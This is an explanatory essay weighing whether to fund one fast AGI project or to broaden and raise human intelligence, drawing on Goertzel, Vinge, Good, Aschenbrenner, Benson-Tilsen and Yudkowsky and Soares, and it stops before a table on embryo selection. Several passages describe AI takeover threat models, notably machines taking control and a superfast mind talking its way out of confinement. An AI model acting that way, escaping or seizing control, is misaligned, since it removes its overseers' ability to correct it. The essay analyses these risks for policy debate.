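# A Diverse Intellectual Community or One Accelerated AGI Project: Which Makes a Good Singularity More Likely?

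## The question and its background

A donor or government that wants the arrival of superhuman artificial intelligence to go well can spend its money in two ways. It can give a single team the staff and computers it needs, hoping that the team builds the first such system soon and builds it well. Or it can fund better education, research into raising human intelligence, and many research groups that start from different assumptions, on the theory that humanity should become wiser before it builds something smarter than itself. People who want much the same future disagree about which approach does more to bring it about.

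In *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, Alexander Kruel put a small version of the question to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, asking what he would do with $100,000 that he had to give to a charity of his choice. Goertzel chose OpenCog, an open-source AI project he had co-founded. Some readers reasonably objected that a founder's opinion of his own project is poor evidence. But Goertzel had also said that with $100 million he would need to look into other charities first, and would not simply give it all to OpenCog. Goertzel did not spell this out, but the size of the sum matters because a donor with $100,000 only has to ask which group would make the best use of the next gift, while a donor with billions partly decides how many groups there will be, how fast they go and whom they hire away from other work.

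### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

The idea that so much could depend on one invention is about as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates it to at least 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat attributes that line to the Cold War. Good thought humanity faced problems, including the nuclear arms race, that only better thinking could solve.

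He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever had to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that most writers leave out this condition.

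Good's premises don't guarantee an intelligence explosion, though he thought one would "unquestionably" follow, because they don't fix how the design time changes from one machine to the next. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each successor needs half as long as the one before. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the endless series fits into four years. If each new design is also twice as hard as the last, the gain is cancelled. Every generation then takes two years, and progress is steady, with no explosion. In general, if the first design takes T years and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the total is T/(1 − r) years when r is below 1, and has no limit otherwise.

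Good, who gave the earliest argument for building quickly, later lost his optimism. In a 1998 biographical note, which his former assistant showed to Barrat, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". His reason was that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the name "Singularity" to the period in which greater-than-human intelligence appears and drives change faster than humans can foresee. John von Neumann had already spoken of a "singularity" in human affairs, but he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress speeding up. Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, but he allowed that it might never come. If single neurons compute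 far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1993 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and hardware progress could stall before closing the gap.

But if the Singularity can happen, Vinge thought nobody could prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that bans one leaves that advantage to someone else. He also doubted that the machine could be confined, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. He did think people were still free to set the initial conditions. Small things trigger even the largest avalanche, he wrote, though people might not know which nudge is the right one. Backing one project and cultivating many minds are two proposals for how to set those conditions.

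Vinge also pointed out three routes to superhuman intelligence besides an AI program: large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, the link between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biologists might find ways to improve the brain itself. He called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA, to contrast it with AI. Much of what he proposed sounded mundane, such as admitting teams of humans and computers to chess tournaments and developing software that helps a group work better than its members do alone. He thought IA was very likely the easier route, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, whereas AI researchers must first find out what a mind is and then build one.

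Vinge had hoped to show that IA was also the safer route, but found that he couldn't. One reader of his draft warned that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. Vinge himself worried that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly, and he thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder. This is conjecture, as he acknowledged, but it counts against the assumption that cleverer people must be safer than clever machines. He did not ask for cuts to AI research, but he thought IA deserved attention because it might give people more options.

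### AGI, alignment and what "positive" requires

Researchers today would call Good's ultraintelligent machine a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly any cognitive task a human can. In a passage that Barrat quotes, Good guessed that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. If that is even roughly right, whoever reaches AGI first may reach superintelligence soon after.

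Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or people in general, intend. This may be a separate problem from making the system intelligent. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) debated the point in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, using the example of an enormously capable machine whose goal is to rearrange every molecule in the universe into the shape of Mickey Mouse. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety, thought such a machine would be unlikely to change its goal. Goertzel doubted that it could exist. He suspected that real intelligent systems are never driven wholly by explicit goals and would tend to drift away from stupid ones. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and added that Muehlhauser had none for the opposite view.

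Much of the later dispute depends on who was right about whether intelligence by itself leads a system to sensible goals. If it does, building superintelligence quickly adds little risk. If it doesn't, somebody has to solve alignment before anyone switches on the first superintelligence, so extra years and thinkers become valuable.

The two men did agree that AGI was likely this century and that a good result would take careful effort. Both also called AGI a potential existential risk, meaning a danger that could kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects.

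A Positive Singularity is one that humanity survives and that goes well by broadly shared human standards. Alignment alone doesn't guarantee this, because a system could do exactly what its makers intend and its makers could be a junta. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* raises a separate concern that even a perfectly aligned system might be too far beyond human understanding for humans to control. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, opposes any plan to hand the future over to AI systems, but grants that once a superintelligence exists, all the known alternatives look even worse in some way. In Vinge's best case, humans would become their own successors, and those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly. People who agree that the Singularity should be "positive" can therefore still want different outcomes.

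### Three meanings of diversity

"Many minds" can mean three things, and arguments about the subject often slide from one to another.

A diverse intellectual community can mean one with more capable people. This could come from better schooling and training in judgement, and possibly from technical means of raising intelligence, such as embryo selection or brain implants. It is diversity only in a loose sense, since a population could become much cleverer while everyone in it thought alike.

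Diversity can mean that researchers bring different methods and assumptions to the same problem, so that if one approach fails, somebody is already working on another. This variety can exist inside one organisation or across hundreds.

Diversity can also mean more rival organisations, each trying to build AGI before the others. They may be very different, or they may all be doing nearly the same thing at the same time.

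Someone can favour diversity in some of these senses but not in others. A person can want the world to train many more virologists and try a dozen kinds of smallpox vaccine, and still be glad that only two laboratories are allowed to keep the live virus. Someone who thinks AGI is similarly dangerous can favour better education and twenty competing theories of alignment while wanting only one AGI project, or none for now.

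Other combinations are possible too. In its statement, OpenAI favours a field in which many companies succeed over a race with a sole winner, arguing that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. As an AI company, it has an obvious interest in that view. It also proposes limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and suggests that those limits could change as human capabilities grow, which would make the ability of ordinary humans one of the things that set the pace. Good's change of heart in 1998 concerned only rival builders. Nothing in his note suggests that he had turned against clever people or varied research.

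Evidence about diversity has to concern the kind of diversity in question. An experiment in which mixed teams solve puzzles better than uniform ones is a reason to fund more lines of inquiry, but it has no direct bearing on whether five companies racing towards AGI are safer than one.

### From a futurist dispute to a current one

The dispute took shape in the 2000s, among futurists around the Singularity Institute and in the early AGI research community. In his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge said the Singularity could be catastrophic and asked what people can do to make the bad versions less likely. The circle was small and the camps overlapped. Commenters under Kruel's post recalled that Goertzel had been the Institute's research director, and one believed that OpenCog had started there.

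These people mostly wrote separately, each arguing for their own approach. There was no single debate over whether to accelerate one project or cultivate human minds broadly. Muehlhauser and Goertzel did answer each other directly, but they spent long stretches on whether probability theory is the right guide to reasoning under uncertainty.

They were also arguing about something that did not yet exist, and forecasts of it were poor. OpenCog's roadmap, as one of Kruel's readers pointed out, gave 2019 to 2021 for full human-level AGI, but those years passed without it.

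By late 2026 the subject was no longer remote. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and announced the beginning of the "AGI era". In November three American companies released flagship models within ten days of each other, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026): Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that on 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in Las Vegas that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. He expected progress to accelerate again in 2027.

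The talk of an AGI era and of the smartest thing in the universe comes from a company with a product to sell. thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but in many ways less useful than what came before it, and mostly kept using a competitor's model. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It cites the pause as an example of a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards.

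## The case for speeding up one well-funded project

In 2006 Ben Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". He believed he already had a workable design for AGI, and that when the Singularity arrived depended mostly on whether anyone would pay him to build it. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, he said he had seven years left (The New Atlantis, 2009).

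Goertzel's case, pieced together from several years of talks, interviews and blog posts, is roughly that researchers know how to build AGI and lack only the money and staff to concentrate on it. He argued that the first superhuman system will shape whatever comes after it, so well-meaning people should build it first. That system could also protect humanity from other dangers and end many preventable deaths, so delay would do harm. A donor should therefore give the next dollar to whichever project has the best chance of building it.

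### Goertzel's argument

His design in those years was Novamente, and OpenCog grew out of it. "Basically, we got the AGI design right," he told Nason (2007) in the interview *Ben Goertzel*, adding that he knew of nobody else who had. Novamente combined three main algorithms. Probabilistic Logic Networks would draw conclusions from uncertain information. MOSES would evolve small computer programs until they met a given specification. A third, modelled on an economy, would select which knowledge the system focused on at any moment.

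Goertzel thought any one of these algorithms could in principle produce a thinking machine, but none could do so on a real computer, because the number of combinations to search grows too fast as problems get harder. If a program can make ten possible inferences at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step arguments. In Novamente, each algorithm would pass parts of its problem to the others, which Goertzel expected would keep the search manageable for all but the very largest problems.

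The system would start as a kind of infant, controlling a figure in a virtual world. A human teacher would play fetch with it, or hide an object and see whether it remembered the object still existed. Later it would go online in a place like Second Life, where millions of people could teach it. Goertzel guessed that it would learn faster than a child and might become an artificial scientist within years. It could then read advanced books on computer science and begin to improve itself. On this basis he told Nason that a Singularity by 2015 was "not an absurdity" and that one by 2020 should be achievable with a concerted effort.

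In a published talk, Goertzel (2007) said that copying the workings of the brain was almost certain to produce AI eventually, but that it would take until around 2040 because neuroscientists understood so little about higher thought. He thought designing a mind from scratch might fail altogether, since people might not be clever enough to do it. But this approach didn't depend on progress in neuroscience, and he thought that with enough funding it could quite possibly produce powerful AGI by 2020. If everything went right, he said, Novamente might do it in five years.

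At the time, Novamente had three people working on it full time. Goertzel's team had built perhaps 40 percent of the system since 2001, mostly in its spare time, and paid its bills by consulting. Customers such as the US National Institutes of Health wanted software to find patterns in data, and none wanted to fund a machine that could reflect on itself.

In 2010 he estimated that working at a reasonable speed would take 33 people at an average of $130,000 a year each, or about $4.3 million in total. With hardware and an office, he rounded this up to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. With that he hoped to build an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the general abilities of a small child. He hoped it would have an effect like that of Sputnik, which made the world take space flight seriously. He expected a good enough toddler to attract money for his project and for others,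 but he needed money to build it first.

Goertzel proposes a larger version in his undated *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc*, an "AGI Manhattan Project" costing hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought it could reach adult human level in three to five years if it were run very effectively. Without large and well-managed funding, he expected AGI between 2020 and 2035. Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project*, a short notice from 2007, observed that the head of an AI company probably has a vested interest in making such claims.

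Goertzel had reasons for wanting AGI early besides wanting it to exist. He thought the first group to build a powerful and beneficial AGI could use it to prevent others from building malevolent ones. He thought it very unlikely that anyone could finish such a project in secret, because a fast project would need too many resources to hide and a slow one would leak. He also worried that nuclear war, bioweapons or nanotechnology might ruin humanity before anyone finished a theory of AI safety, and he thought AGI might help contain these dangers.

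Another argument for speed is that about 60 million people die every year, many of them from ageing and diseases that a superhuman scientist might learn to treat. If, for illustration, $25 million had a 5 percent chance of bringing AGI forward by ten years, the expected gain would be half a year. If AGI could prevent every death, which is a very generous assumption, that half year would save 30 million lives in expectation, at less than a dollar each. Someone who thinks Goertzel is probably wrong about his design could still find this persuasive. But the expected benefit turns negative if haste adds enough to the risk of the system killing everyone. Nick Bostrom later modelled this trade-off in detail.

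Goertzel thought researchers would learn to make AGI safe by building it. He didn't see how anyone could understand its dangers well without first making some fairly smart early versions. An anonymous reader of his 2010 budget replied that he was glad the money hadn't arrived, since nobody had solved the problem of making such a system friendly. Goertzel answered that he had never seen a rigorous argument that humanity must get AGI right the first time, and that theorists working without real systems had made no progress. A funder's money for building AGI is also money for safety if small, early systems resemble later ones closely enough for researchers to learn about the dangers from them. Researchers would learn much less if the dangerous behaviour only appears once a system is too powerful to correct.

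In the same FAQ, though, Goertzel allowed that people might choose to slow AGI development for a while to improve the odds of a good Singularity. When he told Kruel that he would give $100,000 to OpenCog, he added that this did not mean OpenCog should get all of everybody's funding.

OpenCog was short of programmers, so a small gift could plausibly help it a lot. That doesn't mean a government should close down the alternatives and give it their budgets. But if every donor considers only the next small gift at the same time, they can end up putting nearly everything into one project without any of them intending to.

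The argument is weaker in its claim that money is the bottleneck. Goertzel himself told Nason that most past AGI projects had gone wrong "for purely conceptual reasons", not because they lacked hardware or funding. Money is therefore the bottleneck only if this particular design is right, so donors can't assess that claim without being able to judge the design.

### What other AGI researchers expected

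In March 2009, Goertzel and two co-authors put some of these questions to 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers trying to build general AI. Eleven worked or studied at universities, including six PhD students, and 17 of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article, reported the highlights, and a journal published the full results the following year.

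The participants estimated, at different levels of confidence, when AI would reach four milestones: passing a third-grade school test, passing the Turing test (passing as human in conversation), doing scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize, and achieving superhuman intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median participant gave AI a 10 percent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

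The answers behind those medians varied a lot. Elhefnawy (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, counted fifteen of the 21 participants who expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, but a significant share answered "never" to some questions, particularly the one about superhuman intelligence. In *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, destinyland reported that seven expected Nobel-quality work from AI within twenty years, and five expected superhuman intelligence along with it. The participants disagreed about which milestone would come first, but agreed that superhuman AI would not precede the others. One thought the Nobel milestone would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that can do brilliant science would have to hide its superiority to pass as a person.

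On funding, most respondents disagreed with Goertzel's premise. When they imagined $100 billion a year going into AGI research, their estimates for AGI's arrival changed by only a few years. Several thought the money would slow progress because scholars would turn to administration and getting rich. One expected it to corrupt the field and suppress dissenting views. Many believed that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, which no one can produce on demand.

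The numbers on funding are unreliable. According to AI Impacts, a typo made the sum $1 billion in some cases, so participants were considering budgets that differed by a factor of 100. But the reasons they gave don't depend on the exact sum. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported that the experts were especially sceptical of concentrating money in a few approaches. Several preferred modest grants to a variety of groups over a crash programme, and cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large government effort of the 1980s that focused on computers built around logic.

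Goertzel and colleagues thought this scepticism was very likely sincere, since the sceptics stood to gain most from more funding. That is a fair point, but their preference for spreading the money did not go against their interests. A researcher with a small group and an unusual approach would benefit from modest grants to many groups but lose out under a crash programme that chose someone else.

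A single project would also need an owner, and the risk may depend on who that is. Experts in the survey estimated the probability of an outcome that is bad for humanity if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company seeking profit. Four experts put it above 60 percent for all three. Only four gave the same figure for each builder, so most of the others evidently thought the builder mattered, but they disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the AGI itself and others about the people who would control it.

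These people were also optimists, at least about timing. AI Impacts warns that people who attend a conference on building AGI are probably highly selected for thinking it will come soon. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* describes a later poll with similar results, in which Barrat and Goertzel collected answers from 60 people at the 2011 conference. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, and about 85 percent expected it to be good for humankind. The conference had more than 200 registrations, so most attendees did not reply.

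### OpenCog's roadmap and the success of deep learning

OpenCog missed its roadmap's target of 2019 to 2021, but this is weaker evidence against Goertzel than it seems, because his forecasts nearly always depended on funding and he never got the $25 million. Around 2011, an OpenCog developer said that no one could estimate the exact number of years, but that with adequate funding the work was unlikely to take more than twenty.

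A forecast like this is very hard to refute. Goertzel once said that if his estimate of three to ten years turned out to be wrong by a factor of five, he would still think the work about equally worthwhile, and that only a factor of ten would give him pause. That would be thirty to a hundred years, so a donor who funded OpenCog on those terms might not live long enough to see him reconsider. The predicted date also kept moving later. The NESS (2024) reported that Goertzel now expected a superintelligent AGI within three to eight years. By 2024 he wanted a decentralised network of developers to build it.

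The evidence about the design was not encouraging. Goertzel's earlier company, Webmind, had more than 120 employees and was well funded for a short time around 2000, but it didn't produce AGI. He said it had taught him much about what not to do. In early 2007 he called Novamente perhaps 40 percent complete, and in 2010 he gave about the same figure for OpenCog's design. The two designs differed, and a shortage of money could explain the slow progress. But Goertzel also said that 40 percent of a brain doesn't give 40 percent of a brain's function. An investor in such a system has to pay for most of it before finding out whether it works.

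Deep learning turned out very differently. It uses artificial neural networks with many layers, which learn from examples instead of following rules that programmers write. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network they had trained on two video-game graphics cards. Deep learning did not begin with a crash programme, and the AGI-09 participants who expected breakthroughs from a few capable people were right on that point.

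Later research gave the case for money much stronger support. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's prediction error falls as its developers use more computing power to train it. The error followed a smooth curve, proportional to the computing power raised to roughly the power −0.05, so ten times the computing power leaves about 89 percent of the error. The curve held over many orders of magnitude, and even small reductions in error brought large gains in what the models could do. A company could train a few small models and predict fairly well how a much more expensive one would score, whereas OpenCog never had comparable evidence to show donors.

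So Goertzel was right that money could matter enormously, and the sceptics at AGI-09 underestimated it, but he misjudged what it would have to be spent on. He told Nason that hardware would not be the limit, and salaries took up about 86 percent of his 2010 budget. The developers of large language models have had to spend huge sums on computers. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, over four times what Goertzel wanted for his entire five-year project.

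In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centres over four years. That is $125 billion a year, a little more than the sum the AGI-09 participants had struggled to imagine spending well. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown comparing the plan with the Apollo and Manhattan projects as a share of the economy. Brown added that investment on this scale only happens when people have carefully vetted the science. This is doubtful as a general rule, because the Japanese government also thought it had good reasons for the Fifth Generation. But by 2025 investors in deep learning could at least look at a decade of results.

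A funder in 2009 had no such results to look at. The survey listed neural networks among the possible routes to AGI, but no specific technique on the list had strong support from more than a few participants. A strong majority favoured "integrative" designs that combine several methods, as Goertzel's does. If a billionaire had asked AGI specialists which approach to fund on the scale of the Manhattan Project, they might well have recommended something like OpenCog. Today's systems do combine a language model with other tools, such as search engines and programs that run code, so the supporters of integrative designs may have been partly right. But most of these systems' capability comes from a very large neural network.

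The money came after the method had started to work, and it went to several competing companies. This is decent evidence that heavy funding can speed up an approach whose returns have already been measured, but it gives little support for choosing one untested design and funding it in full.

### Safe Superintelligence and a national project

Later advocates of a single project have to explain why one team should build superintelligence when so many others are already trying. They can point to deep learning, so they don't need to persuade anyone that they alone have the right design.

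Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, left the company in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy that June. The company said it would focus on one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing before then. Its founders described safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve together, and planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while always keeping safety ahead. They argued that because the company had no product cycles, short-term commercial pressure could not push it to cut corners.

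Investors evidently liked this. The company raised $1 billion within a few months, with about ten employees, and another $2 billion in 2025. Goertzel's chicken-and-egg problem hardly applied to a founder with Sutskever's record.

The plan does remove one bad incentive. A company with no customers has more time to investigate strange behaviour than one that must release a chatbot every few months. But if safety falls behind, the founders must either slow down, in which case a less careful rival may finish first, or carry on and break their promise. Outsiders also have very little evidence for judging whether safety is ahead, because the company releases nothing they could test.

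A small team is also fragile because its few members may leave or change their minds. Gross left in 2025 and joined Meta. In an interview that November, Sutskever sounded less attached to going straight to superintelligence without releasing anything first. He saw value in letting the world encounter powerful AI, partly because people find it hard to imagine such systems until they see them. This is close to Goertzel's old belief that people learn about AGI by dealing with early versions of it, except that the public would now do some of the learning.

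Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, wanted something far larger. His June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, started from two trends in deep learning. Each year, developers were using about three times as much computing power, and better algorithms were making that power about three times as effective, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold. He concluded that by 2027 AI could make another jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a clever high-school student. He thought this would plausibly be enough for AGI.

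The AGI systems would then do AI research. Aschenbrenner imagined hundreds of millions of them running at once and making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Whoever controlled the resulting superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, possibly enough to disarm a nuclear power. He thought American laboratories were so badly secured that China could steal the key results.

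He concluded from this that no start-up could be left in charge. He expected the US government to take over in some form by 2027 or 2028, probably through a partnership with the leading companies, and to move the core researchers to a secure site. He presented this as a forecast, but he also thought it was necessary, because he believed only a government could protect the work from foreign spies and provide a sensible chain of command for a weapon of this kind.

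Goertzel wanted to hurry so that the benefits of AGI would come sooner, while Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to be far enough ahead that they could slow down at the most dangerous moment and use part of their lead to work on alignment. Two countries in a close race would have no such margin. His plan works only if the lead is real and lasts long enough to use, and if the people in charge are willing to give some of it up.

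He also has a financial interest, having started an investment firm focused on AGI. That doesn't make his trend lines wrong, and many people without such a firm draw similar ones. His argument is more contestable when it moves from the claim that this technology is too dangerous for a start-up to the claim that the American government should build it. The researchers at AGI-09 had no agreed view on whether the US military would be a safer first builder than a company or an open-source project. Aschenbrenner trusts a democratic government with courts, elections and long experience of handling nuclear weapons more than he trusts the board of a private laboratory. People who share his forecasts but not that trust can accept nearly all of his argument and still oppose the project.

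## The case for raising human intelligence broadly

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent years on AGI alignment before he turned to human intelligence amplification, which aims to greatly increase people's cognitive ability by technical means. He thinks alignment lacks good ideas rather than money, and that people of present ability are unlikely to have those ideas in time. He would therefore try to produce smarter people first, whereas Goertzel and Aschenbrenner wanted to gather the best people already available to work on AGI.

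He gives his reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025); the abbreviations stand for human intelligence amplification and existential risk. Like Goertzel, he is recommending his own field, and he says he published his reasoning partly to invite counterarguments. He acknowledges that one of his reasons is deference to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute and also recommends amplification. The essay is mainly about how amplification might help. He calls it a valid objection that some of the added talent would go into making AI more powerful, but he replies only briefly and leaves a full answer for later.

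### Benson-Tilsen's arguments

In one of his arguments, he borrows a test that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed for a broader question. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they asked whether a medically safe way of raising intelligence would have good consequences overall. Many people suspect it wouldn't, because cleverer people might invent worse weapons or oppress everyone else. Bostrom and Ord ask those who think making everyone slightly cleverer would be bad whether making everyone slightly duller would be good.

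Hardly anyone thinks that lowering human intelligence would be good. But a person who opposes both lowering and raising it must believe that it is now at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction would make things worse. Few points on a curve are local optima, so this would be quite a coincidence. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the person owes an explanation, and that without one we should suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey of electricity customers in California. About 60 percent of those with a reliable supply wanted to keep what they had, and under 6 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. The customers with the unreliable service were almost as attached to theirs.

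Sometimes there is a good reason to keep the status quo. Evolution has probably got the ratio of heart size to body size about right, and a country might reasonably keep its old units of measurement because switching is expensive. Bostrom and Ord don't think either argument works for intelligence. Large brains used a lot of energy when food was scarce, but food is now plentiful, and people in the Stone Age had little use for skills like algebra.

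To address the cost of switching, Bostrom and Ord imagine a poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage, and a gene therapy that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison starts to clear, so everyone is about to become cleverer than people were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this, yet letting the water clear has the same result as enhancing people whose water was always clean.

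The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) replied that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord had missed, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than they thought. Bostrom and Ord themselves say the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak.

Benson-Tilsen applies the test to AGI risk alone. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one for it, so raising intelligence would probably help. He grants that this isn't really a proof. The first step, about lowering intelligence, is also much easier to deny than anything in the original test. Brain damage would make most of life worse, but a population not intelligent enough to design computer chips would be in no danger from AGI. Someone who believes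 that lower intelligence would be safer doesn't think the present level is best, so they don't have to explain why it would be.

He therefore needs other reasons, which he says all come from one "core intuition", that it is good to give people more power to understand and affect the world. He thinks people mostly use such power to get what they value and to help those they love, though he acknowledges exceptions, such as people who sell cigarettes or do capabilities research. He offers little here to persuade readers who don't share this intuition about how people behave on the whole.

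His claim that good outcomes are narrow targets is a proper argument. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. Making a pile of nuclear material melt down is likewise easier than getting useful power out of it. If a beneficial AGI also takes much more understanding to build than a destructive one, humanity needs more ideas to build it, and more brainpower to have those ideas. I think the good outcome does take more understanding, but this doesn't settle which outcome people would reach first, and it may be the one that takes less.

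The argument gets stronger if AGI allows only one attempt. Someone trying to build a powerful AI can learn from failure and try again, but someone trying to build a safe one may not get a second try, because the first serious mistake could kill everyone. Benson-Tilsen compares this to designing a government that will serve a country well for a century, which nobody gets to practise. People facing such a problem can't rely on experiments, so they depend unusually heavily on theory and foresight. Goertzel saw no good reason to think there would be only one attempt, and he expected researchers to learn about safety from early versions, which would make exceptional foresight less valuable.

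Benson-Tilsen also says that humanity lacks the necessary ideas. Nobody knows how to align an AGI, or how to persuade almost everyone not to build one for a hundred years. That is fair, but it is harder to know whether smarter people would supply the missing ideas, since some problems stay unsolved for lack of time, data or political will. He would answer that finding the time and the political will are also hard intellectual problems. That may be true, but it is hard to test an argument in which every obstacle counts as a shortage of intelligence.

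His argument about abundance is more speculative. People usually want AGI because it would cure diseases and make everyone richer, so if millions of brilliant people were already doing that, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI developers, and might be kinder to clever children, some of whom he suspects end up in AI because they were bullied or isolated. He doesn't know the share, which he says could be 4 percent or 40. Elsewhere he has guessed that the whole effect on motives is probably not very large, since many developers want money, power or status. Wealth has also not yet discouraged the countries building AGI, which are among the richest that have ever existed.

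His last argument concerns who gets the technology. He thinks most people don't want anyone to build AGI but a few do it anyway, and that societies normally rely on large majorities to restrain such people. A tool that only a few can use helps them escape that restraint, whereas one that everyone can use helps the majority enforce it. The argument therefore holds only "IF it is made widely available" (his capitals). If the method costs as much as fertility treatment does now and nobody subsidises it, the rich will probably get it first, and the same reasoning becomes an argument against the method. One of Vinge's readers had worried about such an elite in 1993.

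### Halting superintelligence first

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to shut down the frontier AI companies first. On the book's website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they explain how amplification would help after that. They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers are not clever enough to know when they have solved it. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold. Science usually survives such mistakes because reality corrects them, but in their view a mistake about alignment could wipe out humanity.

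They hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann could notice their own rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They cite Einstein as an example of what is possible because he arrived at general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. They also think such people would be much safer than an AI of similar ability because these people would have the same kind of brain and basic emotions as everyone else.

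In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky says he spent several years trying to create AI as fast as possible before he recognised that it would not be aligned by default. He and Soares still want superintelligence eventually. But they don't expect today's researchers to solve alignment just because a halt gives them more time, so they also want smarter researchers.

They insist that amplification is no substitute for the halt, because even augmented researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment and could not win a race against companies that skip that work. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, their page for biologists and funders, adds that if these researchers failed at alignment, they might still design better treaties, or speed up medical progress so much that fewer people would see a reason to rush AI. The page calls it very uncertain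 whether any of this would work and recommends exploring several other routes that don't involve AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a narrow version, in which a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" works in a carefully designed institution. They accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab, and they would raise intelligence slowly and choose people who are visibly altruistic. But a small group entrusted with building superintelligence is a single project, and it raises the usual problem of who controls it. Benson-Tilsen wants to raise intelligence in many people, partly because he doubts that anyone can select for wisdom, persistence or philosophical insight. If those qualities have to arise by chance, they are more likely to appear in a large group of intelligent people than in a small one.

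### What embryo selection can do

In fertility treatment, doctors often create several embryos and implant one. Embryo selection for intelligence would mean reading each embryo's DNA, adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants into a polygenic score, and implanting the one with the highest score.

The expected gain is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the couple's embryos multiplied by the best embryo's expected lead over the average, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures spread. Across the whole population, the standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, and about two thirds of people fall within that distance of the average. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points for the predictions. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the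 mean, so choosing one embryo in ten gains 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. The gain grows much more slowly than the number of embryos, as the table shows. Its last column uses a more recent genetic score.

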